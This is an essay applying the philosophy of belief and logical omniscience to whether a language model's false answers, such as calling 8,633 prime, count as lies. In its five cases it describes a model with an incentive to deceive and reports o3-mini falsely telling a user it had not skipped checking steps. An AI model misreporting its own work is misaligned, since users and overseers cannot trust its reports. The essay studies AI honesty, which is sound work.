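# Dispositional and occurrent knowledge as standards for lying by language models

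## The question and the cases it turns on

A lie, in the usual sense, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often state falsehoods that they could have refuted with a little more work, and it is an open question whether such a falsehood can be a lie. Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,633 is prime, and it immediately answers that it is. If the questioner then lets it work step by step, the same model tries dividing by small primes and finds that 8,633 = 89 × 97. The model had everything it needed to work this out when it first answered.

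Someone might call the first answer a lie because the model got to the truth without outside help, and so already knew it, or nearly knew it. It is at least as natural to call the answer a mistake, a bad guess. Or perhaps the model had no view about 8,633 and just produced a plausible word. To choose between these descriptions, we need some idea of what the model had worked out when it answered, and we need to decide whether a speaker already knows the truths it could work out but hasn't.

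### Assertion, lying and accuracy

People normally lie by asserting something, which means claiming that it is the case (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Assertion*). An assertion also implies that the speaker believes the claim. G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the sentence off a worksheet. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on sentences like this, and most of them made the same distinction. Without step-by-step reasoning, they accepted the sentence 40 percentage points more often, on average, when a character read it aloud than when she asserted it. With reasoning, the gap was 53 points. However, the models seem to recall Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences rather than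 reason from what a speaker must believe. So when a model answers a sincere question with "8,633 is prime", its answer has the form of an assertion, but that doesn't establish what the model believes, if anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies when he sends his guards to the cemetery to look for a comrade he thinks is somewhere else, even though the comrade turns out to be there. A false statement is also not a lie if the speaker believes it. If George mistakenly believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, he does not lie when he says so. Philosophers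 dispute several of the conditions, including whether the speaker must believe the statement is false or only fail to believe it is true. Under either version, the fact that 8,633 is composite is not enough to make "8,633 is prime" a lie.

Tests of language models have often blurred the related distinction between accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs match the facts, and honesty, which is whether its statements match its beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, reserve the word "truthful" for a system whose statements match the facts, whatever it believes. A model that says "8,633 is prime" is not being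 truthful in this sense, because the statement is false, but whether it is also being dishonest depends on what it believes.

Nobody has settled whether a language model believes things as a person does, and the people who test models mostly use a working definition. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The puzzle needs no richer notion of belief than this. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their answers. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a given patient should have a test for kidney disease. They then tried to predict some of the answers from a single number inferred from the others, which they interpreted as a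 degree of belief. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The number also changed as the models reasoned. These cases required judgement on uncertain evidence, so the result applies to arithmetic only by analogy, but it suggests that a model's belief about 8,633 may depend on how far into its working one asks.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

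A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, its weights, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The model takes in the existing text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs it through a fixed sequence of layers to produce the next token. One such run is called a forward pass. The software adds the new token to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of *m* tokens takes *m* forward passes. When a reply opens with "yes" or "no", the model computes that word in a single pass, through the same number of layers however hard the question is.

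Chain of thought gets around this limit by having the model write out intermediate steps that later passes can read. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes partial results as being carried through the written output, so they no longer have to fit inside one pass. Reasoning models produce such text before they answer, often where the user can't see it.

A model that answers without written working still does computation to reach its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models answering without reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication and division.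 They improved on these harder operations only when they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens of reasoning for a single calculation. The obvious way to factor a number is to divide it by each prime in turn. For 8,633 this takes 24 divisions, because its smallest prime factor is 89, the twenty-fourth prime and the last one below the number's square root.

A strong model may get 8,633 right immediately, perhaps by noticing that it equals 93² − 4², which factors as (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 45% on fairly easy competition mathematics with no written working. For a model like that, the example can use a harder number, such as 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407. The example only needs a number that the model gets wrong when it answers immediately but right when it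 works through the problem.

### Why computable questions make the problem sharp

If a model gives the wrong capital for Australia, the two main possibilities are that its weights hold the right answer and it said something else, or that they don't hold the right answer. If it gives the wrong factors for 8,633, there is a third possibility. Its weights may not hold the factorisation but still hold everything needed to work it out, such as the list of small primes and a method of division.

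Arithmetic is convenient for studying this because the right answer is beyond dispute and it is easy to test whether a model can reach it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) took 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each one was prime. The models nearly always opened with "yes" or "no", and each got more than half of the numbers wrong. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question, the error rate fell to 10% or less. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment isolates the effect of giving a model room to work, because the weights and the numbers stayed the same.

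When a model corrects itself about 8,633 without new information from outside, the correction doesn't by itself show that it knew all along that the number was composite. The model could have factored 8,633 if it had the room, but it may not have done so when it wrote "prime". Similarly, a student who can do long division might say "prime" at dinner without doing the division in her head. "Could have worked it out" also covers very different amounts of work, from two dozen short divisions to a single calculation that takes tens of thousands of tokens.

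### Five cases

Small changes to the story alter what the model had in hand when it spoke, or why it spoke.

In case A, the opening example, the model answers "prime" without showing any working. It writes no step towards the factorisation 89 × 97 and has no evident motive to deceive. It is able to find the factors but does not use that ability. Evans and colleagues would ask whether the falsehood was "negligent", meaning that a system of its kind could feasibly have recognised it as too likely to be false. This test can fault the answer without any claim about what the model believed.

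In Case B, the model's working reaches 89 × 97, but it answers "prime" anyway. The model has just written down the factors, and its later passes can read them. If it also intends the user to believe the answer, this is about as clear a lie as a language model could tell. It could still be a mistake, since a model might lose track of its own result between the working and the reply.

In Case C, the model says with no working that 8,633 is prime, but agrees when someone asks whether 89 × 97 = 8,633. Zhang and colleagues recorded the opposite error. GPT-4 said that 9,677, which is prime, was not, gave 13 × 745 as its factorisation, and in a separate session rejected 13 as a factor. Checking a proposed factorisation takes one multiplication, while finding one can take dozens of divisions, so the model's later agreement in Case C may depend heavily on the questioner having supplied the factors.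 GPT-4 had produced the incorrect factors itself, which arguably made the correction easier for it to reach.

In case D, the model has a reason to want "prime" believed, and it says "prime" without doing the calculation. For example, its instructions might have it sell an encryption product that is secure only if 8,633 is prime. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) treats lying as something that happens on questions where the model knows the true answer and has an incentive to say something false. In case D the model has the incentive, but it is unclear whether it knows the answer. The case is uncomfortable because a speaker who wants "prime" to be believed also has a reason not to check.

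In Case E, the model says "I checked, it is prime" when it has not checked. This reply makes one claim about the number and another about the model's own conduct, and the model's knowledge of each may differ. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to carry out a short factoring program by hand on 6,340,427 without skipping anything, and then to say whether it had skipped anything. In the conversation they publish, which they say they chose because it was blatant, the model reached "prime" by rough checks, noted in its reasoning that it had skipped steps, and told the user that it had not. It may well have believed that the number was prime, particularly as a comment in the program implied this, but it had just written down the truth about its own checking. When Halstead and Westover deleted the comment, the model still called the number prime almost every time,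 but it claimed much less often to have done the full search.

A false report of checking does not always come with a record like that. Anthropic describes Claude claiming to have calculated the cosine of a large number when the researchers found no evidence of the calculation inside the model, though their method captures only a fraction of what happens there. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, but it had reached the answer another way. A model can evidently misdescribe its own working without any sign that it had a correct description available, so case E has one version close to B and another closer to A.

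Honesty scores depend on how testers classify these cases, especially A and C. Suppose a model calls 40 out of 100 composite numbers prime when it answers immediately, but can factor 38 of those 40 when it has room to work. A tester will record 38 lies if they count whatever the model can work out as knowledge, but may record none if they count only what it has already worked out.

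## Occurrent belief, stored belief and the mere capacity to form a belief

Most of what a person believes is not on her mind. Someone who hasn't thought about her birthplace for weeks can still name it at once, and we would say she had a belief about it the whole time. If a language model's knowledge of arithmetic worked like this, a model that calls 8,633 prime might have believed all along that the number is composite, without thinking of it when it answered. Whether that is a fair description depends on some distinctions philosophers draw between ways of believing something without thinking of it. Philosophers often use the same word for two of these distinctions.

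### Beliefs in use and beliefs in store

*Belief* (2006), Eric Schwitzgebel's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from a contrast between dispositions and occurrences. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, because it only means that she would run one under some conditions. "Corina is running a six-minute mile" reports an event, so it is false while she sleeps. Beliefs seem to divide in the same way. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought seldom crosses his mind. He has the belief occurrently when it does, and dispositionally the rest of the time (some philosophers call this a "standing" belief).

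This often goes with a picture of memory as a warehouse, in which believing something means having a representation of it in storage. Harry's belief about ties is dispositional while the representation sits in storage, becomes occurrent when he retrieves it to reason or plan with, and stops being occurrent when he turns to something else. He doesn't have to work anything out when he retrieves it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that some stored beliefs are easier to reach than others and that different prompts bring up different ones. So a person who fails to produce a belief on one occasion may still have it. For example, someone who can't think of a colleague's surname may remember it as soon as she hears the first letter.

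The meaning of "occurrent" is not as settled as its wide use suggests. According to Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, philosophers usually assume either that occurrent states are conscious or that they are manifestations of dispositions. He rejects both accounts and proposes that occurrent states are active ones. His account is easier to apply to language models than the first, which would require us to decide whether a model is conscious before crediting it with an occurrent belief. But it leaves open which of a model's internal computations count as active.

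### Beliefs that nobody stored

Most people who believe there are eight planets would say they also believe there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10, fewer than 50 and so on without end. They can't store a separate representation for each of these beliefs. The usual solution is to distinguish explicit belief, where a person has a stored representation with that exact content, from implicit belief, where the person believes something without having such a representation. On this view, people explicitly believe that there are eight planets and implicitly believe that there are fewer than 50.

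The distinction between explicit and implicit belief is different from the one between occurrent and dispositional belief. Harry's view of plaid ties is explicit even when he isn't thinking about it. Some philosophers nevertheless use "dispositional" to mean "implicit", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this invites confusion. With both uses in play, "The model has a dispositional belief that 8,633 is composite" could mean either that the fact is stored in the model's weights or that it isn't stored but the model could derive it.

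Two signs that a person implicitly believes something are that they would agree with it at once and that they could easily derive it from things they already believe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, which most people have never considered but which meets both tests. The tests may give different results for the claim that 8,633 is composite. A model that has just answered "prime" may well reject this claim if it has to respond immediately, even though it could derive it given some room to reason. The model then has no implicit belief that 8,633 is composite by the test of ready assent, but it might by the test of easy derivation, depending on how easy the derivation has to be.

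Some philosophers think that the mind's representations are more like maps than sentences. They may not need implicit belief to explain how someone believes that there are fewer than 50 planets, because a map with eight planets on it already shows this. The map view probably doesn't help with factors. A single row of 8,633 dots doesn't show whether the number is prime. Arranging the dots in 89 rows of 97 would show that it isn't, but someone who could arrange them that way would already have factored the number.

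### How quick is quick enough

Daniel Dennett suggested that a person implicitly believes whatever she could swiftly derive from her explicit beliefs. For example, someone who explicitly believes that there are eight planets implicitly believes that there are fewer than nine. But swiftness comes in degrees, so this account draws no sharp line between what someone implicitly believes and what she could derive but doesn't yet believe. Hartry Field and William Lycan discussed this problem in the 1970s and 1980s.

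Composite numbers show how hard it is to separate a stored belief from the mere capacity to form one. Anyone who knows what a prime is can reject 8,634 at a glance because it is even. The digits of 8,631 add up to 18, so it is divisible by 3. Someone who tries each prime in turn will find a factor of 8,617 on the fourth division, of 8,633 on the 24th and of 6,340,427 on the 284th. It seems reasonable to say that a person who has never thought about 8,634 already believes that it isn't prime, but absurd to say the same about 6,340,427. The description stops being apt somewhere in between, but no particular number of divisions marks the boundary. A vague concept can still be useful, as "tall" is, but 8,633 is a borderline case.

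It is also unclear whether swiftness should be measured in time or in steps. A language model can write out 24 divisions in seconds, while a person with a pencil needs several minutes. If time is the measure, the model might implicitly believe that 8,633 is composite and the person might not, even if they use the same method and know the same multiplication tables. Counting steps would treat them the same. Logicians have built formal models of reasoners with limited resources, but someone still has to choose the limit.

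The planets and the factors differ in more than speed. Dennett's criterion starts from what the thinker explicitly believes. Her belief that there are eight planets gets her to "there are fewer than 50" in one obvious step, but to get to 89 × 97 she mostly needs to be good at division. Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to see how know-how could be a kind of belief, unless people have vast numbers of beliefs about tiny procedural details. If long division is a skill, then the result of a long division looks more like something the thinker can find out than something her beliefs already contain.

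Philosophers have also considered a looser kind of implicit belief that needs no derivation. Dennett described a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early, although it contains no instruction to do so and nothing from which such an instruction follows quickly. The habit results from the rest of the design. If an overall pattern of behaviour can amount to a belief in this way, the speed of derivation no longer matters. But this would hardly support crediting the model with the belief that 8,633 is composite, because its immediate answers fit the pattern of a thinker who believes the number is prime.

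### Calling up a belief and forming one

In "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994), Robert Audi distinguished a dispositional belief, which a person already has and calls up when suitably prompted, from a disposition to believe, which is a tendency to form a belief she doesn't yet have when suitably prompted. An observer may see no difference, since the person answers a question correctly in both cases.

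Audi's terms for the parts of a disposition help distinguish a stored belief from the mere capacity to form one. Byerly (2012), in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, explains them with a fragile glass. The "realization conditions" of its fragility are the pressures that would make it shatter, and the "constitutive manifestation" is the shattering. When Harry sees a plaid tie, the manifestation is that something he already accepts comes to mind. Byerly also describes a disposition to believe *q* on coming to believe both *p* and "if *p* then *q*", whose manifestation is the formation of a new belief. Many philosophers who define beliefs by their causes and effects similarly hold that reflecting on premises typically causes belief in what plainly follows from them. If reflection causes the belief, the belief presumably wasn't there before.

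The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions 245 + 382 = 627 as one of the indefinitely many things a person could potentially believe. Suppose a shopkeeper has $600 in her account and two bills, one for $245 and one for $382. She knows all three figures but hasn't added up the bills, and she pays both. She would have held one back if she had believed that they came to $627. If a supplier had asked her beforehand whether she could cover both and she had said yes, she would have been wrong, and perhaps careless. Few people would call her a liar, although she could have found the right answer with ten seconds of addition.

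The shopkeeper is a hard case for Dennett's criterion because she could so easily have added up the bills. If ten seconds counts as swift, then by that criterion she implicitly believed that the bills came to $627 while she was paying them. A defender could reply that ten seconds is too slow, or that she had the belief but failed to use it. The second reply makes it hard to explain her payments by what she believed, and we attribute beliefs in large part to explain what people do. It seems better to say, with Audi, that she was only disposed to believe that the bills came to $627.

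The planet case differs from the shopkeeper's in what would surprise each person. Someone who reads that astronomers have confirmed the fiftieth planet of the solar system will be startled right away, without doing any arithmetic, even if she has never thought about the number 50 in connection with planets. The shopkeeper would not be surprised if her bank told her that both payments had gone through. Philosophers traditionally associate belief with a readiness to be surprised, among other dispositions, which suggests that "fewer than 50 planets" is already part of the reader's expectations while $627 is not yet part of the shopkeeper's. The test is imperfect, since a person's expectations can also be patchy, but it gives a reason to classify the two cases differently that doesn't depend on how long a derivation takes.

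Recalling a stored belief and forming a new one also go wrong in different ways. A person can forget a stored belief or temporarily fail to recall it. Someone who works out the sum can make a mistake in the arithmetic, such as dropping the carry and getting 527. A wrong answer can therefore be some evidence of which process produced it, although a bare "yes" to the question of whether a number is prime is little evidence of either.

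### Doubts about occurrent belief

Schwitzgebel holds that people have occurrent judgments and dispositional beliefs, but no occurrent beliefs. He therefore rejects the seemingly obvious assumption, made so far, that people have both occurrent and stored beliefs.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) first notes that English allows "Corina is running" but not "Armando is believing that New York City may not exist in 200 years". He puts little weight on this grammatical difference and more on the fact that Corina stops running when her workout ends, whereas Armando doesn't stop believing when he starts thinking about lunch. If believing is an event at all, it is a long one, more like being a runner than going for a run.

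Schwitzgebel thinks "occurrent belief" is a misleading name for judging, because it implies that whoever makes the judgment has the belief. Nobody calls the breaking of a thing "occurrent fragility", since sturdy things can break too. In the same way, he argues, a person can sincerely judge something without quite believing it. His best-known example is a professor who affirms racial equality but reacts to people as if she thought otherwise. In a more everyday example, Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and he realises that he must take another route. Yet on each of the next two mornings, he drives towards the bridge.

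Schwitzgebel says that neither yes nor no is quite the right answer to whether Ben believes the bridge is closed as he drives towards it. On his account, believing something means having a cluster of dispositions, and Ben has only some of those that go with believing the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel had already described such "in-between" cases in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000). Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly uses words like "anarquista" as masculine when she is talking about a man. Saying that she believes the rule helps to predict which side she would take in an argument, but would mislead someone trying to predict her mistakes in conversation. Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone has described how she would respond in each situation, there is no further fact about what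 she really believes.

Rival accounts try to give a definite answer about what Ben believes. Some say that he believes what he judges in his reflective moments and drives the old way only out of habit. Others say that people like Ben believe what their conduct shows, or that they switch back and forth, or that they hold both beliefs at once. In a revised version of the essay, Schwitzgebel objects that the switching view does not settle what a person believes while busy with something unrelated. He also objects that, on his own account, nobody can fully believe a thing and its opposite, because the two clusters of dispositions conflict. Those who think the mind has separate compartments will reject that last point. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes models in which a mind keeps its beliefs in distinct fragments, so that a change in one fragment need not affect even closely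 related beliefs in another.

Schwitzgebel also suggests that knowledge may be something like a capacity and belief something like a tendency. He may know that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou even if he usually stumbles when he tries to recall it, and Ben may know that the bridge is closed without fully believing it. Most epistemologists disagree, since they take knowledge to include belief. But if Schwitzgebel is right, showing that a model knew something doesn't establish that it believed it, and the traditional definition of lying depends on what the speaker believes. Ben also once learned that the bridge was closed and can remember it, whereas a model that has never factored 8,633 only has the capacity to work out the factors. It would take a further argument to show that this capacity is enough for knowledge.

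Conversely, Schiller argues in *Phenomenal Dispositions* that a person can believe something without even being disposed to judge that it is so. If that is possible, the model's failure to say "composite" doesn't prove that it lacks the belief, but it does remove the usual reason for thinking that the model has it.

Unlike Schwitzgebel, David Hume treated belief chiefly as an occurrence, a thought that strikes the mind with a certain force. Brie Gertler partly follows him. On a strict version of this view, Harry has no belief about ties while he is asleep, only a readiness to form one, and Audi's distinction loses much of its importance because everything stored is only a disposition to believe. The view also implies that people believe almost nothing at any given moment, which conflicts with how they ordinarily talk about belief. It would at least make case A simple, because if no thought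 that 8,633 is composite was active when the model answered, the model did not believe it.

### Cases A and C again

Without Hume's short cut, case A can be described in three ways. The model may have met the factorisation 89 × 97 in its training data and retained it, in which case it had a stored belief that it failed to call up, like the surname that won't come to mind. If it never retained the factorisation, it may still have had an implicit belief, provided that 24 divisions count as swift. Or it may have had only a disposition to believe, like the shopkeeper with her two bills. The last description seems the most plausible for a model that has to do the whole search, and even more plausible with 6,340,427. On that description, the model didn't believe that the number was composite, but it may not have believed that it was prime either.

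Case C looks like better evidence of a belief, because the model agrees that 89 × 97 = 8,633 as soon as someone asks, but its agreement doesn't show whether it had the belief beforehand. People often recognise an answer that they couldn't have produced. Schwitzgebel mentions the last names of his college acquaintances, and it is natural to say that those names were in his memory all along, since he had learned them. The model, however, can agree by multiplying 89 by 97 when asked. It would then form the belief at that point, and needn't have had any belief about the factors when it said "prime".

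So in both cases it is premature to ask whether the model's belief was occurrent or dispositional before establishing that it had a belief. In the most likely version of case A, the model had only the ability to form one.

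## How much of what follows from its knowledge a reasoner already knows

If we say that the language model in case A has only an ability to form the belief, we assume that a reasoner doesn't already believe everything that follows from its other beliefs. The standard formal model of knowledge contradicts this assumption. In that model, anyone who knows some facts also knows every consequence of them, however long it would take to work out. Logicians call this property logical omniscience, and they have been trying to eliminate it for half a century.

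### Why the standard model makes everyone omniscient

The model goes back to work that Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Suppose Ola knows that it is raining in Leeds but has no idea about York. Then it is raining in Leeds in every world compatible with what she knows, and raining in York in only some of them. According to the model, knowing something just is its being true in every world compatible with one's knowledge. Omniscience follows in three lines:

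1. Ola knows *p*, so *p* is true in every world compatible with her knowledge.
2. *p* entails *q*, so *q* is true in every world in which *p* is true.
3. So *q* is true in every world compatible with her knowledge, which is what the model means by "Ola knows *q*".

These lines apply however hard it is to derive *q* from *p*. If *p* is the basic rules of arithmetic and *q* is the statement that 8,633 = 89 × 97, anyone who knows the rules knows the factorisation. The same goes for a 600-digit number with two enormous prime factors. Ola doesn't even need to know the rules, because a truth of arithmetic holds in every possible world, including every world compatible with her knowledge. The same is true of truths of logic, and *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* points out that their length and the agent's memory, ability and time make no difference.

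Belief works the same way in the model, so a child who gets a sum wrong has contradicted her own beliefs and would meet the belief condition in the traditional definition of lying. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, give two standard examples of how far this is from real reasoners. In the model, anyone who knew the product of two very large primes would also know its factors, and anyone who knew the rules of chess would also know a strategy that never loses.

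Most philosophers want a model of a competent reasoner to rule out Ola knowing that it is sunny and windy without knowing that it is sunny, so the model can't simply drop the requirement that people know the consequences of what they know. The natural compromise of requiring only the obvious consequences also fails because, as Elga and Rayo (2021) explain in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, a chain of obvious steps can end in a conclusion that is not obvious. Factoring by trial division is such a chain. Dividing 8,633 by one small prime is easy, and so is moving on to the next. If Ola always knew the result of the next easy step from what she already knew, she would know the result of the first division, then the second, and so on to the 24th, which shows that 89 is a factor.

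### Repairs that keep possible worlds

One response is to keep the model but claim less for it. Artemov and Kuznets note that logicians sometimes describe such systems as logics of "implicit knowledge" or "knowability", because they capture the information available to someone in principle. For example, a large number already contains all the information needed to factor it. Halpern, Moses and Vardi explain in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that this idealised notion is useful to the designer of a computer network, who can say that one machine "knows" something about another if the first machine's state rules out the alternatives, whether or not it ever computes this.

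Logical omniscience becomes a problem when someone has to act. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note. Watson should obviously look. But standard decision theory assumes logical omniscience, so it implies that Watson is already certain of the answer and that looking would be a waste of effort.

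In 1991 Robert Stalnaker, one of the main defenders of the possible-worlds approach, tried to define knowledge more narrowly than as the information a person has in principle. He suggested that a person's knowledge is the information available to guide her actions, including information she has never used. He also described a simple machine in which information is present but not available, an example that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses at length. The machine takes in two whole numbers, and separate components detect whether each is odd or even. Together their outputs determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on that information until someone adds a third component that compares the outputs.

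Availability is hard to define, however, because information can be available for one purpose and not for another. In another of Stalnaker's examples, most people could confirm fairly easily that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but would struggle if asked for the prime factors of 1,591. Since the two answers have the same content, it is unclear whether these people know the factors.

Stalnaker answered that a mind can be divided into several belief states, which guide behaviour in different circumstances. Elga and Rayo develop this idea with a crossword solver who is looking for a word that ends in "MT". She can spell "dreamt", and would say at once that it ends in "MT" if someone asked, but she can't fill in the blank squares. Elga and Rayo represent her with an "access table", which lists the circumstances she might be in and the information available to her in each. On their view, a competent reasoner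 has every obvious piece of logical information somewhere in the table, but needn't have all of it in any one row. Thinking makes more information available in a given circumstance. When Watson considers a bet on a long and complicated sentence, he attends to its parts in turn, and each part makes another small piece of logical information available from then on. Eventually he has enough to see that the sentence is a contradiction, and he declines the bet.

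This fits the crossword solver well but is less convincing for arithmetic. Within any one row, the old model still applies. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, show that a person who has the premises and the rules of inference together in one belief state also has every conclusion that follows from them in that state. A defender would have to say that people who fail to draw a conclusion never have the premises and rules together in one belief state. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, finds this implausible. A chess player has the rules and the position in mind for a single purpose, and still can't see who will win. The same seems true of somebody halfway through factoring 8,633. She has the number, the list of primes and the method in front of her, but she hasn't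 done the remaining divisions.

Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek instead make belief relative to questions. They treat a question as a way of dividing up the possible worlds according to its answer, so a person can have a belief about one question and none about another, even where an answer to the first would settle the second. This partly fits Stalnaker's example, since "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1,591?" and "What are the factors of 1,591?" are different questions. But the factors of 1,591 are the same in every possible world, so neither question divides the worlds. The account would need something like Stalnaker's further proposal that ignorance of mathematics is really ignorance about sentences, for example about whether the sentence "8,633 is prime" expresses a truth. That question does divide the worlds, because in some of them the words mean something else and the sentence expresses a truth.

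*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that a thinker may be unable to use some information because of how its mind processes representations, even if its beliefs aren't divided into separate stores. Stalnaker's machine seems to be an example. It lacks a component, and it would be odd to say that it holds two conflicting views of the world.

### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

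Halpern and colleagues had already built a model on this basis in 1994. They describe an agent's state as an algorithm and some data. To determine whether the agent knows *p*, the algorithm takes *p* and the data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of *p* if the algorithm returns "Yes". This is written X(*p*) to distinguish it from the idealised K(*p*). "No" means that the agent does not know *p*, not that *p* is false, and "?" means that the agent can't compute whether it knows *p*. An algorithm is "sound" if its definite answers are always right. Halpern and colleagues say that if the algorithm is not sound, the definition describes belief.

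They include the algorithm in the agent's state because being able to run the right algorithm is not enough, as yes-or-no questions show. Suppose one procedure always outputs "Yes" and another always outputs "No". Anybody could run either, and one of them correctly answers whether 8,633 is prime. But being able to run both does not give a person a way of telling whether it is prime, because she also has to know which one to use.

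Logical omniscience disappears, because an algorithm that outputs "Yes" for *p* may not do so for the consequences of *p*. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. Two people receive the same coded message, and one of them has a secret key, such as the factorisation of a particular large number. The coded message contains all the information about the original text, so both know the text in the idealised sense, but only the one with the key knows it algorithmically. Something similar seems true of a model that has never factored 8,633, although it is less clear how to divide a language model into an algorithm and its data, since its weights serve as both. Halpern and colleagues allow that there is often more than one way to make the division, and that a secret key could count as part of the algorithm or the data.

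The drawback is that the model now requires very little. An algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound. The model also sets no general limit on how much computing the algorithm does before it answers, although Halpern and colleagues mention that one could add a limit. Soysal objects that an outfielder who would need to sit down for three hours to calculate where a ball will land doesn't know where it will land.

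### Putting a clock on knowledge

In his doctoral thesis, Ho Ngoc Duc also considers how long reasoning takes. He argues in the section *Why explicit knowledge is not enough* that what an agent can do depends on what it can infer before it has to act, as when a chess player has a fixed time for the next move. He therefore defines a series of notions of knowledge. Kⁿ(*p*) means that the agent, if asked about *p*, can reliably derive the answer "yes" within *n* units of time. K^∃(*p*) means that it can reliably do so in some finite time, however long.

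"Reliably" excludes luck. Duc gives the example of a shooter who once hits a target a kilometre away by accident but plainly lacks the ability to hit it. Likewise, a reasoner who happens to try 89 first will factor 8,633 in a single division, but can't count on doing so.

Artemov and Kuznets credit Duc with introducing quantities but consider his system unfinished, partly because he never specified in detail how an agent would calculate the resources an inference requires. It matters more here that Duc assumes his agents can fall back on a general theorem-proving method, which will find any proof in their logic if it runs for long enough. So K^∃ holds of every theorem, and the agents are omniscient again once the deadline is removed.

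In *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (2023), Soysal replaces Duc's endless series with a single short deadline, ε, usually a few seconds. Roughly, a person believes *p* if she would answer "yes" within ε when asked whether *p* is true, assuming she wants to answer correctly. To know *p*, she must also be right, and perhaps meet further conditions.

Soysal describes a character, Ola, who has never thought about the number 19,822. But Ola knows how to add 2 to a number that ends in 2, and if someone asks what 19,822 + 2 is, she immediately says 19,824. Soysal argues that Ola knew the answer all along, because knowledge is a capacity to act on information and she already had that capacity, even though she needs a tiny calculation to exercise it.

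Ola also knows that her school has 6,299 students. She can order the right number of sweatshirts, but she can't immediately say whether 6,299 is prime. It is, but she doesn't know that, and to establish it by trial division she would have to try the 22 primes from 2 to 79. The contrast is sharper between two numbers she has never considered, 38,624 and 38,629. The first is even, so by Soysal's test she knows that it is composite. The second is prime, and ruling out every possible factor takes 44 divisions. Soysal says that if Ola would need three weeks of thought to answer, she doesn't believe that 38,629 is prime.

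This account allows more beliefs than Audi's distinction might, because it counts some very quick dispositions to believe as beliefs. It also avoids the chain of obvious steps, because the time needed for each easy step adds up and can exceed the limit, ε. Suppose ε is three seconds and Ola needs two seconds to confirm each of two facts. She knows both, but if she needs more than three seconds to confirm them together, she doesn't yet know the conjunction.

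To preserve the idea that learning rules out possibilities, Soysal adds impossible worlds, including worlds in which 8,633 is prime. A world is compatible with Ola's beliefs if everything she can easily compute to be true is true there, and nothing she can easily compute not to be true is true there. The drawback, as Soysal acknowledges, is that the account distinguishes contents so finely that two sentences that seem to mean the same thing will express different propositions.

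### Counting in tokens

Duc and Soysal wrote about reasoners in general and measured their effort in time. Time is a poor measure for language models, because the same model would count as knowing more when it ran on faster chips. The following definition adapts theirs by measuring effort in tokens. A model knows *p* at budget *n* and success rate *r* if it answers correctly in at least a fraction *r* of attempts when asked neutrally whether *p* is true and allowed at most *n* tokens of working.

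The success rate corresponds to Duc's "reliably". Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question, and by guessing it will get a yes-or-no question right half the time. The rate has to cover primes of a similar size as well as 8,633, because a model that calls every number composite would be right every time it was asked about 8,633. The 500 numbers that Zhang and colleagues used were all prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have had a perfect score.

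A further difficulty is that a language model may answer "prime" with no working and "composite" with plenty, so what it believes by this test can depend on *n*, just as what it knows does. This difficulty doesn't arise for Soysal's Ola. In Soysal's formal model, extra time can produce an answer where the algorithm had none, but once the algorithm has answered "Yes", more time never changes that answer.

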